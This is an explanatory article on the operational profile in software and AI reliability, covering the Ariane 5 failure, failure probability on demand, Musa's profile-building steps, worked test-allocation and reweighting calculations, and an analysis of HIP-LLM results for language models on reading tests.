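# The operational profile in AI reliability: data, libraries and settings as the operating environment of software

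## Reliability and the operational profile

The reliability of a system is the probability that it works without failure for a stated period, or for a stated number of tasks, under stated conditions. For a bridge or a computer chip, those conditions are physical, such as load, temperature and vibration. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system that exists as software, the conditions that matter are mostly the data it receives, the programs it runs on and the settings its operators choose. Software engineers describe the expected use of a program with an operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the demands and relevant conditions the program will meet in use. A reliability figure for software holds for only one operational profile. The same code can have a very different figure under another profile, so a long record of good service under the first may be weak evidence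 of reliability under the second.

### Ariane 5, flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movements in space. The unit had worked on Ariane 4, and the project reused it with practically the same design and software.

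One routine in that software aligns the measuring platform before launch. It serves no purpose after lift-off, but the designers of the earlier Arianes kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight so that ground crews could resume a countdown halted in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Crews used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 has a different preparation sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it for commonality. The routine computes a value related to horizontal velocity and converts it from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, the value exceeded the limit and the computer in the backup unit shut down. The active unit, running identical software, shut down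 about 0.05 seconds later. The rocket's main computer then processed a diagnostic bit pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The unit had passed rigorous tests by its supplier, which covered every physical factor in its environment and went beyond what the engineers expected on Ariane 5. Nobody had tested it on the Ariane 5 trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory data out of the unit's requirements and specification. Simulations of the complete flight used software models in place of the two real units. The engineers had looked for conversions of this kind and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal one, because they reasoned that physical limits or a wide margin would keep the values small. This reasoning was sound for Ariane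 4, since the Inquiry Board found that the horizontal variable cannot reach the limit in those 40 seconds on an Ariane 4 trajectory. After the accident, investigators ran the same software with the actual trajectory of flight 501 and reproduced the failure.

The overflow led to the loss of the rocket because of a second mistake, a specification that required the processor to stop whenever it detected any exception. That rule makes sense for random hardware faults, where a working backup can take over, but two units running the same software on the same inputs fail together. The Inquiry Board accepted the arguments for leaving the real units out of the simulations as technically valid, but still saw a definite risk in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation. Its tenth recommendation was to include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. This means the written description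 of the operating environment has to cover the values that reach the software as well as vibration and heat.

### Failure, exposure and environment

A claim that a system is "99.9 per cent reliable" is incomplete unless it specifies failure, time and environment, the three elements named by Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

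A failure occurs when the system does not deliver the required service, so a reliability claim depends on the requirements. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories, who did much to shape the field, and Ackerman wrote an early guide to statistical testing, *Quantifying Software Validation* (1989). They count a correct answer that comes too late as a failure if the requirements set a time limit. They also distinguish a fault, which is a defect in the program's instructions, from a failure, which happens when a run of the program encounters that defect. Requirements are harder to specify for a language model than for a telephone switch. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that factual correctness may have an objective answer, while the acceptable tone of an email depends partly on the user.

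The oracle is the procedure that decides whether an outcome counts as a failure. It may be an automatic check against a specification, a panel of reviewers or another model acting as judge, and it can miss real failures or flag acceptable outcomes. Studies of self-driving cars, for instance, often count every disengagement as a failure. A disengagement occurs when the automated system hands control to a person or a person takes over. A nervous test driver who takes over more often therefore raises the failure count, even if the car hasn't changed.

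Exposure is the amount of use that a reliability claim covers. Calendar time is a poor measure of it for software. Musa and Ackerman write that "a piece of software that is never executed never fails," and they measure exposure in hours of processor time. Hong and colleagues suggest counting calls to the algorithm for AI components and miles driven for autonomous vehicles. For systems that act when asked, a natural unit is the demand, which is one occasion on which the system is asked to do its work, such as one image, one question or one whole conversation.

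The choice between those units changes the reported failure probability. Suppose each reply of a chatbot fails with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others, and each conversation has ten replies. About 9.6 per cent of conversations then contain a failure. Two assessors of the same service could therefore publish correct figures almost ten times apart if one takes the reply as the demand and the other takes the conversation. Zhao adds that an assessor who takes a whole task as the demand, such as resolving a billing dispute, must also decide where the task ends and how to score a customer who gives up halfway.

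Hong and colleagues distinguish the physical environment, such as temperature and humidity, which matters for hardware, from the environment defined by the training dataset. An object that never appeared in the training data may lie outside the environment for which the system is fit, even when physical conditions are mild. They consider the software environment usually more important for AI reliability.

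For a system that answers demands, the basic figure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails on the next demand drawn from its expected use. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, reserves the term for dangerous failures, but software testers also use it for whatever failures a reliability claim covers. If this probability is p and demands are independent, the reliability over n demands, meaning the probability that none of them fails, is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a thousand, a user who makes a thousand requests has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failure. Zhao credits an earlier framework, HIP-LLM, with the first formal definition of reliability for language models. It is likewise the probability of failure-free operation over a stated number of future tasks, sampled independently from a given operational profile.

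For systems that run continuously, reliability is measured with a failure rate. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour of execution, the probability of t hours without failure is e^(−λt). As an example of how to state reliability, Musa and Ackerman give a probability of at least 0.995 that the software will run for 1,000 processor hours without failure. This corresponds to a λ of at most about five failures per million hours. Their example also includes a confidence level and the condition that the software runs in a "probabilistically defined environment", by which they mean an operational profile.

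### Why a deterministic program has a failure probability

A program without randomness gives the same output every time it gets the same input from the same starting state. The Ariane software, for example, would have overflowed on every repeat of flight 501. Such a program has no parts that wear out, and whether it fails on a particular input is already determined, so it may seem odd to speak of the chance that it fails.

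Zhao, following a long line of work on software reliability, attributes the uncertainty to the assessor, who does not know which inputs and conditions trigger the program's faults or which inputs and conditions will occur in use. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, because enough study of the program would reduce it. The second kind, called aleatory, would remain even if the assessor knew everything that triggers a fault.

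The balance between uncertainty about the inputs and uncertainty about which inputs cause failures differs from case to case. The Ariane engineers had little doubt about the inputs, since they had planned the trajectory, but they didn't know that this trajectory would trigger a fault. A single realistic simulation would have shown them. The operator of a public chatbot cannot list the questions users will ask next month or the ones the model will get wrong.

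Exhaustive testing would remove the need for probability, but it is feasible only for trivial programs because others have too many distinct input combinations. Musa and Ackerman note that an input that runs correctly can differ by one bit in thousands from one that fails, so success on one input does not prove that similar inputs will succeed. They concede that a purist may find a statistical answer unsatisfactory, but reply that it is the best available in this situation. The concession is fair because a proof of correctness, where one exists, is stronger than any failure rate, although it too holds only for the inputs and conditions that the specification covers. A language model that chooses its words partly at random adds chance inside the system, but the case for using probability would hold without it.

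### The number of faults is a poor guide

Counting faults is a poor way to measure reliability, because some faults almost never cause failures. The classic evidence is E. N. Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, published in the IBM Journal of Research and Development in 1984. As Zhao reports the result, about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class in which each fault surfaced, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Such faults are found because a widely sold product accumulates years of use quickly. With 5,000 copies running, such a fault causes a failure in one of them about once a year.

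Zhao illustrates the finding with a hypothetical calculation. Removing a hundred faults that each surface once every 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2 a year, ten times as much. A program with many faults can therefore be more reliable than a program with few. In their course slides *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Williams and Musa (2014) add that some faults stay latent forever and so never affect the reliability that customers see.

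Adams's figure weighs faults only by how often they cause failures, but a rare failure can still be fatal. It also describes IBM's products as customers used them at the time, so the 5,000-year interval depends on both the fault and the use. The unprotected conversion caused no failure on Ariane 4, and by Adams's measure it would have looked like the most harmless kind of fault. It caused a failure on the first flight of Ariane 5, which was a faster rocket.

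The same point affects how engineers should test. Zhao separates debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can fix the underlying faults, from acceptance testing, which treats the system as if it were already in service and estimates how often it will fail. Debug testing rightly favours hard and suspicious cases, so its failure count is a poor guide to how the system will perform in ordinary use. To estimate that performance, acceptance testers need a description of ordinary use.

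### Writing down the expected use

Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, dates the operational profile to a book he published with Iannino and Okumoto in 1987. He says its original purpose was to specify how people use a system so that testing could be as realistic as possible and reliability measurements would reflect that realism. The early definition used inputs and their relative frequencies. Since no one can attach a probability to every possible input, practitioners group them. The encyclopedia article *Software Reliability Theory* defines the profile as the set of operations that the software can execute, each with its probability of occurrence, where an operation is a group of runs that typically involve similar processing. For example, "answer a question about an invoice" could be one operation, and its runs would be the thousands of ways of asking.

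In 1993, Musa set out the best-known procedure for building a profile in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering*. Its five steps start with the people who buy the system and end with the work the software does. At each step, the analyst divides the use of the system into categories and estimates the share of each.

The analyst begins with the customer profile. Customers are the people or organisations that acquire the system. Those who will use it in much the same way form one group. A hospital and a bank may buy the same product but use it for very different work.

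The user profile comes next. Users are the people who operate the system, who are often not the people who bought it, and one customer group may contain several kinds of user. If the same kind of user appears in two customer groups and has the same habits in both, the analyst can merge those users into one group.

The system-mode profile divides use by the state in which the system runs, such as normal traffic, overload, start-up or maintenance. Modes have a separate step because the same task can behave differently from one mode to another. On Ariane, "on the pad" and "in flight" were two modes, and the alignment routine had a purpose only on the pad.

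The analyst then draws up a functional profile for each mode, listing the tasks, or functions, users want done and how often they want each one. Functions describe the system from the outside, so the analyst can list them before anyone has designed the software. Developers can use these frequencies to decide where to focus their effort.

The operational profile comes last, once there is a design. It translates functions into operations, which are the tasks as the system carries them out. One function often becomes several operations because the software handles some instances of it differently.

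Not every product needs every step. A tool built for a single customer, for example, has no customers to divide into groups. The procedure has also changed. In Musa's 1999 talk *How is an Operational Profile Developed?*, the analyst starts by listing whatever initiates operations: types of user, external systems, and the system itself. In the talk's example, a call-forwarding service, the initiators include the telephone network as well as the subscriber. Musa gives a probability of 0.18 to one of the service's operations, an answered voice call to a subscriber without a pager. Starting from initiators is useful for AI services because other programs and scheduled jobs can call a model with no person present, and an analyst who starts from customers may overlook them.

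To estimate the shares, Musa and Ackerman recommend talks with customers and users, special studies of existing systems and, once the product is in the field, built-in meters that count transactions or commands. Large products also need a way to limit the variety. *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability* (Juhlin, 1992) describes how AT&T Bell Laboratories split the profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile to reduce the wide variation among customers to a set of environments that testers could build. The method for defining and developing a profile is still less settled than the five steps suggest. A survey, *Software testing with an operational profile* (2014), sorts the many variants into a taxonomy and lists many open questions, and critics have objected that Musa's version leaves out files, operating systems and other software.

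### A worked example

A hypothetical language-model assistant handles incoming letters, and one demand is one request about one letter. The developer expects 70 per cent of requests to come from insurers and 30 per cent from clinics. At the insurers, claims handlers make 80 per cent of the requests and auditors make 20 per cent. At the clinics, receptionists make all of them. The assistant has an interactive mode and an overnight batch mode. Claims handlers make 75 per cent of their requests in interactive mode and the rest in batch mode. Auditors use only batch mode, and receptionists use only interactive mode.

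The assistant has three functions, which are summarising a letter, drafting a reply, and extracting names and dates into a database. Overnight it only does extraction. In the interactive mode, claims handlers ask for summaries and replies equally often, while receptionists ask for a summary 20 per cent of the time and a reply 80 per cent of the time. Each share is a share of the level above it, so the probability of a branch is the product of the shares along it.

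| Customer | User | Mode | Function | Product of shares | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Claims handler | Interactive | Summarise | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Insurer | Claims handler | Interactive | Draft reply | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Insurer | Claims handler | Overnight | Extract | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 | 0.14 |
| Insurer | Auditor | Overnight | Extract | 0.7 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 | 0.14 |
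| Clinic | Receptionist | Interactive | Summarise | 0.3 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Clinic | Receptionist | Interactive | Draft reply | 0.3 × 1 × 1 × 0.8 | 0.24 |

Adding up the branches gives the functional profile: 0.27 for summaries, 0.45 for replies and 0.28 for extraction. The design splits each function into two operations, because typed letters go straight to the model while scanned letters first pass through a character-recognition program. Suppose scans make up a third of the letters to summarise, a fifth of the letters that need a reply and three quarters of the letters in the overnight batch. The tester then divides a budget of 500 test cases among the six operations in proportion to their probabilities.

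| Operation | Probability | Test cases out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a typed letter | 0.18 | 90 |
| Summarise a scanned letter | 0.09 | 45 |
| Draft a reply to a typed letter | 0.36 | 180 |
| Draft a reply to a scanned letter | 0.09 | 45 |
| Extract from a typed letter | 0.07 | 35 |
| Extract from a scanned letter | 0.21 | 105 |

The last step assumes that each function's proportion of scans is the same whoever makes the request. If clinics receive far more scanned letters than insurers, and those letters are also harder to read, the analyst should keep the clinic and insurer branches separate down to the bottom of the tree. A finer tree is more faithful to actual use, but it needs more data, and each added level introduces estimated shares that may be inaccurate.

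This allotment follows Musa and Ackerman, who select test cases in proportion to the frequencies in the profile. Within each operation, the tester should still draw letters at random from realistic ones. Ninety clean, short, typed letters would satisfy the table, but the developer would learn little from them about the letters clerks receive. If the draws are independent, the oracle is accurate, and the configuration stays fixed and resets between demands, the share of failures in the test estimates the probability of failure on demand, weighted by the profile.

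Buyers can also use an operational profile to decide whether to accept software. In the acceptance test that Musa and Ackerman describe, the supplier and buyer first agree on a profile, then draw test runs from it at random. In their example, the required rate is 0.1 failures per processor hour. After failures at 8 and 16 hours, there is not yet enough evidence to decide, so testing continues. When the third failure comes at 62 hours, the buyer can accept the software. Without an agreed profile, the supplier could reach 62 hours before the third failure by running easy tasks.

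Allotting tests in proportion to use gives rare operations too few tests when their failures do serious damage. Suppose that one request in a thousand tells the assistant to delete a client's record. A set of 500 tests would include, on average, half a test of that operation. The tester can run fifty such cases instead if the estimate corrects for the excess. Two failures among the fifty then add 0.001 × 2/50, or 0.00004, to the estimated probability of failure on demand. Counting them as two failures in 550 tests would overstate their contribution about ninetyfold. Zhao describes the general method, importance sampling, which tests failure-prone cases more often than they occur and reweights the outcomes. Musa and Ackerman use a cruder correction when testers cut repetitive cases to save time. They divide the failure rate seen in the test by a compression factor, which is two in their example.

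Such corrections do not help if the profile itself is wrong. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) compared the reliability that Bell Labs engineers expected of a large industrial system with the reliability they measured in its beta test, and attributed the discrepancies to differences in operational profile. The engineers had used a profile to drive their testing.

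### Security, safety, robustness and accuracy

Security means protecting systems and assets against threats, including deliberate attack. An attacker picks the inputs that do the most harm, even if those inputs are rare in ordinary use, so a low failure rate under an operational profile is weak evidence of security.

Safety is freedom from intolerable harm. As Zhao observes, frequent harmless errors can make a system unreliable without making it dangerous, and a safety argument needs a hazard analysis, which a failure rate does not provide.

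Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working when its inputs or conditions vary. Hong and colleagues call it closely related to reliability, but say that reliability focuses on time, meaning whether the system keeps working over the intended period. A robustness test can show that a camera system fails in fog without any estimate of how often it will operate in fog.

Accuracy on a fixed dataset is the share of its items that a system gets right. The mixture of items is a test profile, the distribution from which the test cases came. The dataset's compilers may have chosen that mixture for difficulty, coverage or convenience. Zhao allows that an accuracy score can support a reliability claim if the assessor states what counts as a failure, justifies the link between the sample and the intended use, and quantifies the uncertainty.

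## Why the same system has different reliability under different profiles

Suppose the letter assistant from the worked example fails on 1 per cent of requests about typed letters and 5 per cent of requests about scanned ones. In the developer's profile, 61 per cent of requests are about typed letters and 39 per cent are about scanned ones, so the probability of failure on demand is 0.61 × 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.05, or about 2.6 per cent. The insurers and the clinics run the same software, but their failure probabilities differ from this figure because their proportions of scanned letters differ. Scans make up 46 per cent of the insurers' requests, mostly because of the overnight extraction, which gives a failure probability of 2.8 per cent. At the clinics, scans make up about 23 per cent of requests and the failure probability is 1.9 per cent.

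### Failure probability as a weighted average

To put this in general form, sort all demands into classes so that each demand belongs to exactly one. Let wᵢ be the share of use that falls in class i, and let qᵢ be the probability that the system fails on a demand from that class. The probability of failure on demand is then

p = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₖqₖ.

The users determine the shares, and the system, as judged by the oracle, determines the failure rates. Zhao writes the sum with one class for every possible input. For a deterministic program, each q is then 0 or 1, and p is the combined share of the inputs that cause a failure.

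Profiles used in practice have coarser classes, so using the sum means assuming that a class keeps its failure rate when its share changes. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) make this assumption for web services in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*. They acknowledge that analysts often choose such assumptions for convenience and that the assumptions may be wrong. In the letter example, the assumption would fail if the clinics' scans were harder to read than the insurers', so the analyst would keep the two branches separate.

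Variation inside a class matters more for AI than for most older software. A calculator that ignores spaces returns the same answer however the user spaces the sum, but a language model may answer one wording of a question correctly and fail on an equivalent one. Zhao therefore adds a second distribution for how often a given group of users chooses each wording or format for the same demand. An analyst who has sampled wordings in realistic proportions has accounted for this variation and should not count it again as a separate risk.

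### Several tasks in a row

The probability of n independent demands without failure is still (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the weighted average failure probability. The HIP-LLM framework in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds on this formula. The exponent magnifies differences between profiles. Over 50 requests, a clinic has a 38 per cent chance of seeing no failure and an insurer 24 per cent, although their failure probabilities per request differ by less than one percentage point.

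The formula gives the wrong result when each user keeps to one kind of task. Suppose a system succeeds on 90 per cent of one kind of task and 60 per cent of another, and use is split evenly between them. If everyone mixes the two kinds at random, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. If half the users do only the first kind and half only the second, about 18 per cent of all ten-task runs are free of failure, but the figure is 35 per cent for the first group and 0.6 per cent for the second. To know what users experience, an operator needs the mix of tasks for each group as well as for the whole service.

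### How far a change of profile can move the result

Let w and v be two profiles over the same classes. The difference between their failure probabilities is the sum of (wᵢ − vᵢ)qᵢ over all classes. The shares in each profile add up to one, so any share that some classes gain, others lose. Call the total gain d. Statisticians know d as the total variation distance, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences |wᵢ − vᵢ|. In the worst case, all the use that moves leaves the class with the lowest failure rate and arrives in the class with the highest. This gives the bound

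|p(w) − p(v)| ≤ d × (q_max − q_min).

With only two classes, the two sides are equal. The share of scans differs by 0.233 between insurers and clinics, and the failure rates of the two classes differ by 0.04. The product is 0.0093, the gap between 2.8 and 1.9 per cent before rounding.

Pietrantuono and colleagues give an example with five classes, which they call partitions. A service handles 4,000 requests and fails on five. Two of the failures are among the 300 requests in the first partition, and one is among the 1,500 in the third. Adjusted for the small number of failures, their estimated failure rates are about 0.0099 and 0.0013, the highest and lowest of the five partitions. Under a profile that gives the first partition 10 per cent of use and the third 40 per cent, the service's expected failure probability is 0.0026. Swapping those two shares raises it to 0.0052, and giving all five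 partitions equal shares makes it 0.0036.

The swap moves 30 per cent of use from the best partition to the worst, so it reaches the bound exactly. The failure rate rises by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but that doubles it. For a highly reliable system, an assessor should compare the bound with the required failure rate, because even a very small change in reliability may be larger than the total failure rate allowed.

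A developer can also use the bound to make reliability less dependent on the profile. If the system fails equally often on every class, changing the shares of the classes doesn't change its overall failure rate. Reducing failures in the worst class narrows the spread, even when that class is too rare to affect the current average much.

### Two language models on two reading tests

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded by newer models. Two of the test sets measured reading comprehension. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions and 55.2% of the RACE-H questions correctly. Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% on BoolQ and 84.0% on RACE-H.

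The researchers then assumed three profiles in which RACE-H questions make up 10, 51.7 and 90 per cent of use. They took the middle figure from the sizes of the two datasets and chose the others to show how the profile affects reliability, so none describes real users. Weighting the scores by these shares gives the probability of success on the next task. The ten-task figures below also assume that tasks are independent.

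| RACE-H share | GPT-4o, next task | Sonnet 4.5, next task | GPT-4o, ten tasks | Sonnet 4.5, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 51.7% | 0.724 | 0.869 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.588 | 0.846 | 0.005 | 0.19 |

GPT-4o's score falls by 28.6 percentage points between the first row and the last, while Sonnet 4.5's falls by 4.8, although the same 80 per cent of use moves in both cases. Before the experiment, the researchers had suggested that general-purpose models might be less sensitive to the profile than specialised ones. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, so its result counts against that suggestion.

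The ranking of the two models also depends on the profile. GPT-4o scores higher on BoolQ alone, but Sonnet 4.5 overtakes it when the RACE-H share, r, passes about 3 per cent, the point where 0.909 − 0.357r equals 0.900 − 0.060r. This crossing point is uncertain because it depends on GPT-4o's lead of only 0.9 of a percentage point on BoolQ. With 3,000 questions per model, the standard error of such a difference would be about 0.8 of a point, so Sonnet 4.5 might well be ahead under every profile. Its lead on RACE-H is large, so there is much less doubt that it does better when RACE-H dominates.

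That gap is puzzling because GPT-4o-mini, the smaller and cheaper model in the same family, scored 0.820 on RACE-H. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's 0.552 to a weakness of the model, but a fault in the prompt or the scoring could produce the same number. The paper is also inconsistent about the order of some models. Its description of the graphs puts Claude Haiku 3.5 last on RACE-H, but its results table gives Haiku the highest score, 0.859. The table is the better basis for calculation because it gives the proportions of correct answers. These problems don't affect the arithmetic of the weighted average, but they are a reason not to judge either model by this example.

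### How HIP-LLM handles uncertainty

A score from a finite test only estimates a class's success rate, and some classes have few tests. HIP-LLM (*Reliability Engineering & System Safety*, 2026) addresses this by arranging classes in a hierarchy. In the experiment, the whole model is at the top, with two domains below it, coding and reasoning. The subdomains of coding are MBPP (basic Python exercises) and DS-1000 (data-science problems), and those of reasoning are BoolQ and RACE-H.

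Each subdomain has an unknown success rate, and the framework assumes that the rates within a domain come from a common distribution with an average μ and a strength ν. A large ν means that the rates are close together. Results from one subdomain therefore inform the estimates for the others in its domain, which statisticians call partial pooling. The estimate for a subdomain with thousands of tests depends almost entirely on its own results, while the estimate for one with a handful depends more on the rest of the domain. The framework then takes the weighted average twice, first across the subdomains in each domain and then across the domains, to estimate the reliability of the whole model. In the main experiment, reasoning had a weight of 0.851 and coding 0.149, again in proportion to the sizes of the datasets.

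Domains do not share information in this way. The researchers argue that coding and law, for example, draw on largely separate skills, so failures in one reveal little about the other. This is a judgement about the model, and an assessor who disagrees can place both under a new common domain so that they share information.

Bayesian methods such as this one need a prior, a distribution that expresses what the assessor believes before seeing the test results. Reasonable people may choose different priors, and with few tests the choice can affect the answer. HIP-LLM therefore accepts a set of priors and reports the range of answers they produce. For example, after a coin lands heads three times in ten tosses, an assessor with one prior might estimate the probability of heads at 0.36. If the prior can be any Beta distribution whose two parameters lie between 1 and 3, the estimate can range from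 4/14 to 6/14, or 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper uses this example but gives a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which is inconsistent with its own formula.) For a language model, the assessor might say that success in reasoning is probably between 80 and 90 per cent, and that this belief deserves as much weight as 30 to 100 observations. The framework turns such statements into ranges for the parameters that govern μ and ν.

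The band of answers also changes with the number of future tasks. In the experiment it was narrow for one task, widened up to about six, and then shrank towards zero. This happens because a small error in a success rate s changes sⁿ, the chance of n successes in a row, by about n × sⁿ⁻¹ times that error. For s around 0.85, this factor is largest when n is about six. Over long runs the band is narrow because the model will almost certainly fail at least once.

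### What a test without failures can show

When a system must fail very rarely, the assessor often hopes to see no failures in testing. If the true probability of failure on demand is at least 1 in 1,000, the chance that n independent tests drawn from the operational profile all succeed is at most 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent at n = 2,995. An assessor who runs 2,995 such tests without a failure can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000. The confidence level means that a system with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass this test at most one time in twenty.

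As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed is three divided by the failure rate to be ruled out, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests. If the plan allows for one failure, the 1-in-1,000 claim needs about 4,740 tests. The assessor has to settle on that plan before testing starts, because adding tests only after seeing a failure gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

A clean record of this kind is weaker than it may sound. HIP-LLM gives a standard formula for the expected probability of success on all of the next m tasks. If the assessor starts with every failure rate equally likely and then sees n successes and no failures, the formula reduces to (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 2,995 successes, which are enough to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected probability of completing the next 2,995 tasks in use without a failure is almost exactly one half.

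### A class that nobody tested

Now suppose that 2 per cent of real use belongs to a class that the testers left out, such as handwritten letters. The 2,995 successes still limit the failure rate on the other 98 per cent to 1 in 1,000, but there is no evidence about the rest. In the worst case the system fails on every handwritten letter. The bound for the whole service is then

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02098,

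or about 2.1 per cent, twenty-one times the original claim. Further tests of typed and scanned letters cannot bring it below 2 per cent.

A few tests of the missing class lower the bound far more. If 149 handwritten letters, drawn at random, produce no failure, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate for that class is at most 2 per cent. The bound for the whole service then falls to 0.00098 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 0.14 per cent. This bound combines two statements that each have a 5 per cent chance of error, so the overall confidence is at least 90 per cent instead of 95.

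If the testers had sampled from the true profile, about 60 of the original 2,995 tests would have been handwritten letters. They drew from a different population, which usually happens because testers do not know that a class exists or have no examples of it. Zero failures in a test can therefore mean either that the system works well or that the test profile omits the cases where it fails.

### Reweighting old tests

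When the test profile and the operational profile cover the same classes in different proportions, the assessor can often correct the estimate without running new tests. Suppose a team has run 900 easy cases with 9 failures and 100 hard cases with 10 failures. The raw failure rate is 1.9 per cent. If real use is half easy and half hard, the weighted failure rate is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 5.5 per cent, because each hard case now counts nine times as much as each easy one.

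The correction makes the estimate less precise because half of it now depends on 100 tests. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tests that would carry about the same information. The usual formula is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 360, compared with the 1,000 tests the team ran. With 990 easy cases and 10 hard ones, the effective sample size would be about 40.

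The formula is only a guide because it assumes that results vary equally in every class. In this example, the hard cases fail more often and vary more, so the 1,000 tests give only as much precision as about 230 tests drawn directly from the new profile. Importance sampling can also increase precision. If most failures happen in a rare class, running extra tests there gives a more precise estimate than running the same number of tests in natural proportions.

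According to Pietrantuono and colleagues, an earlier paper by Miller and others proposed that a team whose tests have revealed no failure could discard surplus tests or run more, instead of changing the weights. To match an even split in the example above, the team could discard 800 easy cases, leaving 200 tests, or add 800 hard cases, for a total of 1,800. Discarding tests is simple but wastes evidence. Running new ones is the best option if the team has the resources and the assessed version is still available to test.

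Zhao states that weighting cannot replace observations from regions that the tests excluded. A class with no tests has no results to weight. If an analyst drops the empty class and rescales the remaining weights to add up to one, the calculation still returns a number, but it depends on the unstated assumption that the missing class fails as often as the average of the others. In the handwriting example, the analyst would report a bound of 0.1 per cent when the evidence supports only 2.1 per cent. Partial pooling also produces a figure for an empty class, by borrowing from neighbouring classes. That figure can be a reasonable guess about Python exercises of a slightly different kind, but it remains an assumption until someone runs the tests.

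Zhao recommends checking for gaps in coverage, extreme weights and a low effective sample size before relying on a reweighted result. These checks do not test whether the target profile is accurate, and for AI services the usage shares in that profile are estimates from logs and samples.

### When tests are not independent

The figure of 2,995 assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose they are replies from 599 conversations, with five replies in each. If the replies in a conversation always succeed or fail together, they amount to only 599 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. If the correlation is weaker, a correction from survey statistics divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 2,995 replies are equivalent to about 1,000 independent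 tests, which gives a bound of roughly 0.3 per cent.

Conversations are one source of correlation among several. Zhao points out that requests to a language-model service may also share a user, an incident, a snapshot of retrieved documents, a cache or a route through the servers. Image datasets can contain near-duplicates, and adjacent miles driven by a car share road and weather. An analyst who treats such results as independent will report an interval that is too narrow. Zhao advises testers to record where conversations begin and end, the order in which they ran, and what the system retained between them. Nobody can estimate the correlation afterwards without these records.

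Clearing the context between tasks removes one of these links, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues did so in their main experiment. They also ran 300 BoolQ questions in a single session, keeping the full history, which grew to about 201 kilobytes. To see the effect on their estimates, they raised the assumed success rate on BoolQ from 0.915 to 0.940 and then 0.945, and found that the results changed smoothly at every level of the hierarchy. They conclude that the framework is robust to a realistic amount of dependence. The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because it represents dependence only as a change in the average success rate. Correlation can reduce the information in the tests without changing the average, so a proper check would also have to widen the intervals.

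### How much errors in the profile matter

Early studies of profile error reached conflicting conclusions. *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors* (Musa, 1994) found, according to Pietrantuono and colleagues, that the error in the reliability estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the occurrence probabilities in 99.4 per cent of the configurations studied. This may happen in a program with many operations because each operation can have a small weight in the average. If an operation accounts for 5 per cent of use and the analyst gets its share wrong by a tenth, only half a percentage point of use is assigned to the wrong operations.

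Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, also found that errors in the profile did not heavily affect the predictions of reliability-growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from the record of failures as testers find and fix its faults. The paper compared the predictions of several models with the real improvement, under various profiles, of a system whose faults were known in advance. The effect of profile errors depended on how accurately the team had tested the system. This fits the bound, since when thorough testing brings every class down to a low failure rate, the rates differ little between classes and a wrong profile has little effect.

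Chen, Mathur and Rego found the opposite with simulated programs. In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, they generated random flow graphs to stand for programs, introduced errors into the profile and applied four growth models. The error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. (Pietrantuono and colleagues describe the growth as linear, but the word in the study's abstract is "nonlinearly".) With fixed failure rates, the weighted average can change only in proportion to changes in the shares. In a growth model, errors in the profile also affect the estimate by changing which faults testers find and remove, which may explain the nonlinear growth.

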